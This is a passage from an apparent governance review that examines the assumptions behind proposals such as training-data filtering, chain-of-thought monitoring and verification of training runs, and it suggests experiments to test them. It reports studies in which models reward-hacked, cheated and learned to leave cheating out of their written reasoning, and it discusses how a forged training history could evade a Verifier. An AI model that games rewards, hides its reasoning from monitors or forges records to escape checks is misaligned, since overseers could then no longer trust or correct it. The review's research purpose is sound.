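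Dangerous projects usually require both facts and skills. Someone making a biological weapon must solve practical problems in the laboratory, which multiple-choice questions do not test. Filters are also better at recognising facts than skills. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about a subject, when ideally it would remove the text that most improves the dangerous ability, some of which may look unrelated.

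It is unclear whether filtering will keep working as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford found that its effect grew with model size, but warn the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples a filter misses, or from material they find with a search tool. Kyle O'Brien, in a LessWrong shortform post, expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

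### What a filtering requirement could achieve

A rule requiring developers to filter out weapons material would still make misuse harder for people with little expertise. They would have to find the missing documents, judge which ones to trust, and then fine-tune the model on them or put them in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can easily find the material, the user could have found it without the model. The effect of filtering would also survive the ordinary fine-tuning that companies do for their own purposes.

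Filtering could also delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford's document filter had the same effect on medical text as reducing training compute by a factor of 30. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would offset that reduction in about two years. Offsetting the factor of 7,000 from word-level filtering would take them about five. These are rough illustrations, because the factors come from small models and measure how well those models predict text, but even a two-year delay would give governments and companies time to prepare.

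For hacking, a filtering requirement would achieve much less. After the removal, K3.1 Pro still solved about four out of five tasks on Moonshot's test, more than twice as many as K3. A regulator that accepted filtering as sufficient would have approved a model much better at hacking than its predecessor.

Besides filtering, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by stating that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier. This condition depends on what the finished model can do, so it can hold even if the filter failed. But Moonshot used its own test, and Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison.

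A regulator should test the finished model, including after fine-tuning and with relevant documents in the prompt. Inspecting the filter is a poor substitute, since Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier made the result slightly worse. It is also harder to prove that a developer left something out than that it used particular data.

Filtering also has drawbacks for legitimate users. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model trained on less material about attacks may be worse at this. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the restricted material later without training a second model from scratch.

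## Relying on a model's written reasoning to stay informative

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model can still watch how the model uses it. This is easier with reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. In the seventh proposal, a second AI system, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and flags signs of a plan to cheat, deceive the user or cause damage. The developer can then block the response or have someone review it.

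Developers and regulators have begun to rely on such monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or release. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify things like harmful intent in a model's actions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

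The proposal assumes that if training neither rewards nor punishes what the reasoning contains, the reasoning will keep revealing what drives the model's behaviour. A developer can meet this condition by hiding the reasoning from whatever grades the model. Whether the reasoning then stays informative depends on how models learn.

### What the position paper asks for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the idea prominent. The paper, by researchers from universities, government institutes and rival companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

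The case for relying on written reasoning starts from how developers usually train reasoning models. The grader scores only the final answer, so training changes the reasoning only in ways that help the model reach high-scoring answers. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

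Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning, necessity and propensity. On hard tasks, it may be unable to find the answer without writing out its steps. On easier ones, it may only have a tendency to write them out, which training could change without making the model less capable. The researchers could not tell how much each reason had contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

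"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in new models' system cards, and consider the scores when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper also allows developers to accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's alignment.

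The paper takes no position on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might then train their models to write reasoning that looks harmless, to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The paper also does not specify what score would be high enough for a developer to rely on monitoring.

### Penalties on the reasoning itself

In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to leave out the signs but continued to cheat. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several later studies in which pressure from a monitor also made reasoning less informative.

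Google produced a similar effect by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, had also applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

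The model discussed shortcuts less openly as training went on, with hacking-related terms becoming 61 percent less frequent. Meanwhile, features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number grew in line with those features, to 126. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer that counted only suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement while cheating increased by about a quarter.

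Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. In that run, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the other run.

The comparison does not show that ungraded reasoning is trustworthy. A constant frequency of these terms suggests that training did not suppress them, but the model may have taken many shortcuts it never mentioned. Even at the start of the penalised run, the model left about one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned. A small run is also weak evidence of what much longer training or other kinds of pressure would do.

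An auditor with the training code could easily look for direct pressure on a model's reasoning by checking whether the grader received that reasoning. This check would miss other pressures, which come from ordinary training choices.

### Pressure from rewards on the final answer

The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answer. Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model to give answers that look good could therefore change its reasoning too, even if the grader never reads that reasoning.

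Yan and Hewitt tested a different problem, a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Developers cannot avoid this entirely, because nobody can write a perfect automatic check for every complex task. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models, with about 20 to 120 billion weights, on three tasks. One copy of each model received a correct reward and another received a flawed one. Both rewards depended only on the answer. A monitor then read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

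The table gives averages for the models that received the flawed reward. The monitoring score combines the share of cheating the monitor catches with how reliably it clears honest work. A perfect monitor would score 1.

| What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured | Answers that cheated | Monitoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
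| A comparison of two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one by a Gemini model | 98% | 0.02 |
| A correct computer program | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18 percent of the cheating. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times as long as allowed, although the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09, because even a stronger monitor cannot recover information that the reasoning lacks.

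These results contradict the assumption in its general form, since nobody had rewarded or punished the reasoning. But the argument from necessity does not apply to cheating this simple, because a model can write too much, or prefer one company's responses, without planning it in writing. The flawed reward also favoured the wrong behaviour on every example, while a commercial training run presumably mixes good and bad rewards. And a real monitor could read the answer and count the words.

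When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitoring score stayed about the same, at 0.19, so the conflict between prompt and reward was not the only cause.

They also found a partial remedy that does not require knowing in advance how a model will cheat. After a first training run, another language model compares high-reward and low-reward answers and describes what seems to be rewarded. The developer then trains the original model again, adding this description to half of the attempts, so that the model learns to write about the reward it is pursuing.

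The method raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 18 to 85 percent. The models still cheated in 79 percent of their answers, down from 87 percent, so the method mainly makes cheating easier to detect. It requires a second training run and causes more false alarms, especially on the response-comparison task, where the monitor also flagged models that had received the correct reward.

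Models also differ in how openly they reason about cheating. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two open-weight models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but Kimi did not. A monitor that worked well on GPT-OSS could therefore miss the same behaviour in Kimi.

### Length penalties

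Every word of reasoning takes computing time, so developers have a commercial reason to reward brevity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of rewarding brevity by training the 120-billion-weight version of GPT-OSS with a penalty on long reasoning. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so ratings of 4 and 3 give a score of 3.46.

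On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200, a total drop of about 8 percent. The drop was smaller on competition mathematics and a broad test of knowledge. The decline was mild but had not stopped when the experiment ended.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse it with further training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. For a prompt x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and answer o. The reward for a pair is

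r = (1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the length of the answer in tokens, p(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives to the answer after that reasoning, and the sum covers all n pieces of reasoning for the prompt. Suppose there are four, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07, divided by the answer's length. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help anyone predict the answer.

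This training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. In a smaller model that had learned to hide failed programs from a monitor, it raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 percent.

The method departs from the usual advice, which is not to train the reasoning directly because doing so can teach a model to conceal things. Anwar and colleagues reply that ordinary training already shapes the reasoning, and that their reward does not use a monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning.

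### Training on the output of other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. OpenAI found that both this practice and reinforcement learning can increase controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. A model that cannot control its reasoning cannot deliberately keep something out of it, so greater controllability removes one reason to trust the text. A highly controllable model may still conceal nothing, and OpenAI calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

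The effects of this pressure could also spread between developers. If a company penalises its model's reasoning and others train on that model's output, their models might pick up its habits even if those developers never grade reasoning themselves. OpenAI's finding does not show that this happens, but it is a reason to ask where the training data came from as well as what the grader could see.

Developers may not notice high controllability until long after a release. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a controllability test than all current models, but the test did not exist when the model came out.

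### Reasoning that hard tasks require

The strongest argument for monitoring depends on a model's architecture, not its habits. Most leading models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the stack. To do more work on a result from the top layer, the model has to write a token and read it again at the bottom.

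As a simplified example, suppose that a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A task with 1,000 sequential steps then takes at least ten passes, and the model has to carry intermediate results through its written text at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues infer that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory for any sufficiently difficult task. They expect this text to be readable by default, because the model learns from pretraining on human text to use words in their ordinary sense.

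Measurements from 2025 support this for the models of that time. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) introduced the legibility and coverage ratings that Anwar and colleagues later used. Emmons and colleagues applied them to five reasoning models on difficult questions, counting only correct answers because a correct answer shows that the model did the necessary reasoning somewhere. Average legibility was between 97 and 99.9 percent of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95 and 99 percent.

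These figures support a narrower assumption than the one the proposal needs. They show that a reader could usually follow the reasoning to the answer, but they would not reveal a model that planned a safe response and then gave a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues leave this kind of mismatch, which resembles what Yan and Hewitt saw in the word-limit task, to separate tests. The ratings also describe how models behave by default, not how they behave when trying to evade a monitor.

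The argument from necessity applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. OpenAI found that models do better without written reasoning when their base model, the model produced by pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, which developers try to reduce by scaling up pretraining, so the same progress also improves how well models do without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship.

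Changes to the network's design can have the same effect. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before writing a token. If the 100-layer network in the example looped four times, it could perform 400 steps per pass and would need to write only two intermediate results, instead of nine, to complete the 1,000-step task. In September 2026, Constantin reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's Pachocki, who had helped write the 2025 position paper, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

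Some serious harms may not require much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage or a model's escape from its developer's control would probably require long planning. But as companies trust AI agents with more important work, a single bad action could do great damage. An agent with access to a payment system, for instance, could misuse it without an elaborate plan.

A safety case based on monitoring must therefore also establish what the model can do without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities without the chain of thought, to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without it. Draganover wants every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A regulator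 could use those figures to suspend a safety claim once this ability passed an agreed limit. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, so a claim that holds for one model may not hold for its successor.

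## Which of these assumptions can be tested now

The assumptions behind the seven proposals fall into three kinds, and each needs different evidence.

Engineers can make exact replay work by writing the right software, and if an honest repeat doesn't match the original, they have found a bug to fix. It is still unclear how much overhead this adds. According to *OVIG*, exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training environments. But DeepSeek made its training deterministic with little overhead, and Open-1B's fivefold slowdown came from supporting very different chips.

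Five proposals depend on statistical regularities, or patterns measured in training runs: honest repeats of a training run end close together, models briefly memorise recent data, compute tracks capability, filtering removes abilities, and written reasoning stays informative. Experiments can estimate how strong each pattern is and how often it fails. If 300 honest runs all showed a pattern, a researcher could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such runs lack it. But that estimate would apply only to runs like those tested, and nobody can train 300 frontier models. A regularity may also weaken once a rule depends on it. For example, a compute threshold gives developers a new reason to look for methods that need less compute.

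Trajectory uniqueness is a claim about every possible adversary, and two of the other proposals also depend on such claims. Proof-of-Learning assumes that no one can forge a proof with much less work than honest training takes, and the memorisation test assumes that no Prover can fake the expected pattern.

### Why tests cannot confirm a claim about every adversary

One working forgery would refute the assumption of trajectory uniqueness, but failed attempts would show only that the methods tried do not work. Researchers cannot sample attacks at random as they can honest training runs, and a real attacker will use the best method available, not a typical one. Choi and colleagues cite three 2022 papers with attacks relevant to Proof-of-Learning, which appeared in 2021.

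*SciCheck* treats part of the problem as statistical. Two honest runs from different random starts end at different but equally valid weights, so the Verifier checks whether a submitted run looks like something the declared procedure would produce. The Verifier can measure how often honest runs pass this check, but not how often a forger who has studied it will pass.

Cryptographers handle this difficulty with reductions. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a protocol efficiently could also efficiently solve a known hard problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash. Years of failed attempts to solve that problem then count as evidence that the protocol is secure. With such a reduction, a governance protocol's security would still be unproved, but it would no longer depend on how neural networks train.

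Parts of the existing schemes already have cryptographic support. Once a Prover has published a hash of its data, it can't substitute other data without finding a second input with the same hash. Liu and Sharma prove a limit on the chance that their certificate passes when it contains a given number of false updates, assuming nobody can break the hashes and signatures. *ZkAudit*, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), has a developer commit to its data and weights and prove that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about both.

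These results establish that a declared history is valid, but they don't rule out another valid history. A Prover that found one could run it, and every update in the resulting certificate would be genuine.

Of the arguments for uniqueness, the one by Choi and colleagues about rearranged networks comes closest to a reduction. It treats the hash function as perfectly random, so a forger can only guess seeds. The rest depends on distances between sets of weights, which anyone can measure.

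### The seven assumptions compared

The scales in the table are only roughly comparable, because some researchers trained whole models and others only fine-tuned them.

| Assumption | Largest test so far | Next test | Who could run it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repeats end close together | Fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights, in *OVIG* | Repeat stretches of Open-1B's training on several types of chip | A university group | Honest repeats differ as much as falsified ones |
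| Nobody can find a second valid history | ResNet-50, an image classifier, by Fang and colleagues | Measure distances between rearranged weights, then hold a forgery contest | Anyone for the distances, a standards agency for the contest | One working forgery |
| Models briefly memorise recent data | 1 billion weights, by Choi and colleagues | Test late checkpoints of larger models, and reinforcement learning | A university group | An honest checkpoint with no trace of its latest data, even in a large sample |
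| Engineers can make replay exact at a bearable cost | 1.61 billion weights on different hardware, by Donaghy and colleagues | Repeat an hour of a frontier run on matching chips | A frontier developer | Mismatches that engineers cannot remove without a large slowdown |
| Training compute tracks capability | Frontier models, mostly with outsiders' estimates of compute, by Ho and colleagues | Compare actual compute at each stage of training with test scores | Frontier developers and an auditor | Models from the same period whose scores bear little relation to their compute |
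| Filtering removes an ability | 6.9 billion weights, filtered from the start, by O'Brien and colleagues | Test facts and skills separately | A well-funded university group | The filtered model performs as well as the unfiltered one |
| Ungraded reasoning stays informative | About 120 billion weights, by Yan and Hewitt | Count unmentioned cheating on hard tasks in commercial training | Frontier developers | Frequent cheating on hard tasks that the reasoning does not reveal |

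There is already evidence against two of these assumptions. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which counts against treating that figure as a lasting marker of the frontier. Yan and Hewitt found that a model's reasoning often failed to reveal simple kinds of cheating, even though no grader had read it. Whether this also happens on tasks that require long reasoning is not yet known.

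Outsiders could run the following five experiments with public models and data. The cost estimates assume $2 an hour for an H100 chip, running at 40 percent of its peak speed unless stated otherwise, and leave out salaries.

### Distances between rearranged weights

The permutation argument of Choi and colleagues requires many rearrangements of a trained network's hidden units to lie far apart. Open-1B is a convenient model for checking this, with 24 layers of 5,632 hidden units, each with 6,144 weights of its own. Rearranging the units moves each unit's weights into another unit's place, so if every pair of units in a group is at least d apart, two arrangements of the group that differ in m places are at least d√m apart.

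Even ten units have about 3.6 million arrangements. Any two of these arrangements differ in at least two places, so they are at least 1.4d apart. Larger groups allow greater distances. For any arrangement of 100 units, at most 100!/51! arrangements differ from it in fewer than 50 places. A researcher who keeps choosing arrangements and discarding those that differ from a chosen one in fewer than 50 places will therefore end up with at least 51!, or about 10⁶⁶, arrangements that are all at least 7d apart.

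The experiment has three steps:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of hidden units in each layer.
2. For several values of d, find the largest group in which every pair is at least d apart.
3. Check whether d√m exceeds twice the tolerance that a Verifier would allow on the final weights.

The first step takes about 10¹³ operations, which an H100 can do in well under a second. Researchers could therefore repeat the measurement on the largest open-weight models and on checkpoints from different stages of training.

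If no layer had even ten units that were far enough apart, this form of the argument would fail for that model. A good result would support the argument's one unproved premise, but only for the case of a forger who searches for a lucky seed. Someone might still design data that steer training to the target from almost any starting point.

A better test of that possibility would be a contest that publishes a model with its true transcript and offers a prize for a second transcript that follows the rules on seeds and data order. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model would suit this because training it takes only about five H100-hours, so contestants could make many attempts. Baker and colleagues call for adversarial testing of verification methods by companies and intelligence agencies, or through a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. If nobody won, that would not prove that the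 true transcript is the only valid one, but it would be stronger evidence if the prize was large and the contest stayed open for years.

### Memorisation late in training

Choi and colleagues tested late checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. Researchers can extend this test to the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion. They would sample 0.1 percent of the data from each of the last 18 segments and calculate the losses of each of the last 18 checkpoints on those samples. This would take about 11 H100-hours. They should first confirm which version of the dataset the model used, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found a mismatch for another Pythia model.

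Open-1B allows a finer test because its developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, compared with every 1,000 for Pythia. No document appears twice in Open-1B's training data, so researchers could measure how quickly the memory of a segment fades without repeated documents distorting the result. The last 40 billion tokens cover about 42 checkpoints, and testing each checkpoint against the data from every segment in that period would take about four H100-hours.

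Researchers would repeat the data-order test at each checkpoint. If the model has not memorised a segment's points, about half of them should exceed the median. With 10,000 points, chance moves that share by only about half a percentage point, so even 52 percent would be a clear sign of memorisation. A share close to 50 percent would mean the test does not work for that checkpoint.

Neither model covers the hardest case, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero, as it does for some developers. Open-1B's fell to a tenth of its peak. To test this case, a team could restart Open-1B from the checkpoint at 360 billion tokens and train it on the same remaining data with a learning rate that falls to zero. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch, this would take about 310 H100-hours and cost about $620.

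### Memorisation in reinforcement learning

A test for reinforcement learning needs a log of the model's attempts, so the simplest approach is to do a new training run. At each update, a model with 7 billion weights would make 32 attempts at each of 64 questions. The software would train the model on a random half of the attempts and store the rest. Both halves come from the same model and questions, so any systematic difference between them afterwards must come from training on one of them.

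For each attempt a, let s be +1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The researchers would then calculate

T = s · [log p(a | W_after) − log p(a | W_before)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and the two sets of weights come from checkpoints ten updates apart. A positive T means that the model has become more likely to repeat a success or less likely to repeat a failure. General improvement should raise T for both halves. The Verifier needs T to be higher, on average, for the attempts used in training.

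With 500 updates and 2,000 tokens per attempt, the run would take about 200 H100-hours, or $400, if the chips averaged a tenth of their peak speed. If the two halves had the same average T over many thousands of attempts, the log would have left no measurable trace of this kind in the checkpoints. A Verifier would then have to replay updates or find another test. A clear difference between the halves would show only that the test works on honest logs, because a Prover might still select or invent attempts that pass.

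### Reproduction error on different chips

Published measurements of reproduction error come mostly from small models or fine-tuning. With Open-1B, researchers can measure this error in language model pretraining by starting from identical checkpoints and using identical data.

A team would take the checkpoints at about 50, 200 and 380 billion tokens and train from each for 100 steps with ordinary PyTorch software. It would do this three times on each of five types of chip, at least one of them not made by Nvidia. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between two results by the average distance that the weights moved:

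e = 2‖Ŵ − W‖ / (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the starting checkpoint, and W and Ŵ are the two results. An exact match gives zero. Two runs that moved equally far but at right angles give about 1.4. Dividing this way lets the team compare stages of training in which the weights move at different speeds.

The team would also produce false segments by replacing 1, 5 or 20 of the 100 batches with other text. If honest repeats on different chips differed from each other as much as false segments differ from honest ones, no fixed tolerance on this distance could separate honest segments from false ones at that spacing. The team could then repeat the comparison with segments of 10 steps, or with matching chips only.

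The whole experiment would take about 260 H100-hours, or $520, if every chip were as fast and cheap as an H100. Older chips would take longer. A second round should use a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI development, lists this routing as one reason repeated runs of a finished model can give different results. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through a different part of the network, so measurements on Open-1B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, may understate the problem.

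### Filtering facts and skills separately

The filtering experiments so far suggest that facts are easier to remove than skills, but they used different models, filters and subjects. A controlled experiment would filter out one harmless subject that involves both facts and skills. Fortran would suit this because filters can easily recognise it, it has many procedures of its own, and it shares most of its logic with other programming languages.

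A team would train four models that differ only in their data:

- The first trains on everything.
- The second trains on data without any Fortran programs or documents about Fortran.
- The third loses the same amount of randomly chosen code in other languages, to measure the effect of having less code.
- The fourth trains without programming code of any kind.

Each model would then answer factual questions, such as what a built-in Fortran procedure does, and skill questions, in which it would see two versions of a short program and identify the one with a bug. The team would ask the skill questions both with and without the relevant manual page in the prompt.

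If a skill comes mostly from general programming, the model without Fortran should guess at the facts but find most of the bugs when it has the manual page. The model without any code should do badly on both. If the model without Fortran failed to find the bugs even with the manual page, general programming would explain less of the skill, and a strict filter might remove more of a model's hacking ability than Moonshot's results suggest. If that model answered the factual questions well, either the filter missed too much material or the model could infer the facts from other languages.

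At the scale O'Brien and colleagues used, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, training one model takes about 15,800 H100-hours, and training all four would cost about $127,000. A pilot with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens would cost about $3,300, but models that small may be unable to find bugs even without filtering, so the team should train and test the unfiltered model first. Fortran is also only a stand-in, and a bug in a short program is much easier to find than a flaw in a web browser.

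### Tests that need a developer's cooperation

The remaining tests in the table require information or equipment that only frontier developers have. Outsiders who study compute and capability mostly work from estimates. They would need to know how many operations each model used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating training data, and how each model scored on a common set of benchmarks.

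*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The aim is to make a verifiable slowdown in AI development possible. If the reports also gave the total compute for each model, researchers could use them to test whether compute thresholds still make sense.

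Testing exact replay at frontier scale requires a cluster like the original. For a run on 32,000 H100s, the computing time to repeat one hour would cost about $64,000. That is less than 0.05 percent of the cost of a 90-day run, although moving the cluster off other work would add to the expense. To test whether reasoning stays informative, a developer would have to check its own reinforcement learning for cheating that does not appear in the model's reasoning. Google did something similar with the small run in which it had accidentally penalised the reasoning.

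Outside auditors may soon have better access to AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor could run several of these tests with a company's training records if the company agreed to share them. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot programmes, through voluntary company commitments or in collaboration with government AI institutes.

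### Funding in 2026

Some funders and companies supported closely related work in 2026. In May, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted more than 100 researchers and engineers at the workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*. The organisers offered quick grants for research on the subjects discussed, and the funder Coefficient Giving opened an incubator for people who want to start or join organisations working on them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal in a call that includes AI verification. This amount is several times the computing cost of all the experiments above except the filtering one.

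Much of the workshop concerned finished models, such as how to prove which version a company is running. Participants named verifying training, including the amount of compute used, as a direction for future research. Anthropic's public commitment in this area, to build a prototype that links a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, also concerns finished models. But researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on cryptographic proofs of how much compute a training run used.

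Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered technical governance and international coordination. Companies also paid for some of the most useful experiments. Gensyn trained Open-1B and published checkpoints that three of the five experiments could use. Liu and Sharma developed their certificates at Microsoft Research and have opened a public leaderboard where other developers can submit certified training runs.

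The British government funds related research on a larger scale. ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, has a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal securely with one another, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. Part of the programme offers teams between £100,000 and £3 million each to turn "empirical security into provable guarantees". Trajectory uniqueness lacks similar guarantees, but the programme covers interactions between agents, not training records. AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, has announced 60 grants from an alignment research project that has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* supports research on forecasting and measuring misalignment, which could include work on whether written reasoning stays informative.

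Researchers in the United States and China have also begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) examines what the two countries could learn from past cooperation. Experiments on public models would suit this collaboration, because each side could repeat the other's measurements without revealing anything about its own frontier systems.

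## Designing rules that still work when an assumption fails

Cheap experiments could soon settle some of these questions, but no experiment can confirm a claim about every possible forger. Anyone who writes rules for AI training today has to expect some of their assumptions to turn out false. Well-designed rules can make a false assumption easier to notice and limit the damage it does.

### Slopes and cliffs

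In a scheme with graceful degradation, the Verifier's chance of catching a violation falls gradually as an assumption goes from completely true to completely false. The Verifier can also tell how far along this decline the scheme is. In a brittle scheme, the chance of catching a violation stays high and then drops suddenly.

Random re-running assumes that a false segment always fails when the Verifier repeats it, but the method becomes less reliable only gradually as that assumption weakens. Suppose that 10 percent of the segments are false and the Verifier checks 100. If every false segment fails, the Verifier is almost certain to catch at least one. If only half of them fail, the chance is still 99.4 percent. It drops to 63 percent if one in ten fails, and to 10 percent if one in a hundred does. A Verifier that discovers that only one in ten fails can raise the chance to 95 percent by checking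 300 segments.

Shavit's chip inspections depend on nobody being able to construct a second valid training history. As long as that holds, a plan with a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run keeps that chance. Once a Prover can reliably construct a second history, the chance falls almost to zero, and inspecting more chips does not help. Limiting the computing power available for forgery, as Baker and colleagues suggest, makes this failure harder to bring about because the forger then needs a method that fits within the limit. If someone finds such a method, the chance of detection still drops suddenly.

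It helps little that a rule fails gradually if nobody notices. If honest models stopped memorising recent data, the Verifier would see more false alarms from the memorisation test. By contrast, the penalty that Google accidentally applied to a model's reasoning made the model look more honest while it cheated more. Compute thresholds can also weaken unnoticed, because a regulator that tests only models above the threshold will not learn how capable those below it have become.

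### Design choices

The Verifier should use a weak statistical test to choose which segments to re-run, not to decide whether the Prover is guilty. Choi and colleagues do roughly this. Their Verifier re-runs a segment if the Prover could have skipped too much of the data, if the validation loss jumps, or if the weights moved much further than in neighbouring segments. It also re-runs some segments at random, partly because if the Prover trained on extra data in every segment, the larger weight changes would look normal.

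The Verifier then re-runs everything on the list. Even a failed re-run only "warrants further investigation", such as repeating the segment several times to confirm that the reported checkpoint lies well outside the range of honest results. But if a segment fails the data-order test again with a larger sample, the protocol allows the Verifier to reject the transcript without a re-run. A more cautious rule would require a re-run in that case too.

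Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the low-compute tests wrongly flag 2 percent of honestly reported ones. Almost every honest developer would fail if each flag counted as a verdict, but if each flag only triggered a re-run, the Verifier would repeat just 20 segments. If models began to memorise less and the rate of false flags rose to 10 percent, the Verifier would have to repeat 100 segments. It would see from this increase that the assumption was weakening, and honest developers would still pass the re-runs. If the low-compute tests stopped finding falsely reported segments altogether, the random re-runs would still catch some.

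Rules should also make the Prover commit to its data and settings before training. In Shavit's version, the chip's firmware logs a hash of this commitment and later takes a snapshot of the weights at a random moment, so the Prover commits without knowing which weights it will have to explain. The hash still binds the Prover to that data and those settings if an assumption about training turns out to be false.

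Commitments also let the Verifier apply better tests later. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely until methods for detecting disguised code improve. The Verifier could then catch a cheating Prover in 2030 even if its transcript passed in 2027. Storing the checkpoints as well would be expensive, since each one may take terabytes.

If the open problems in his framework prove unsolvable, Shavit writes, its guarantees may have to be "scaled back". A rule can specify in advance which weaker claim remains. For example, a certificate for a model could contain three separate statements:

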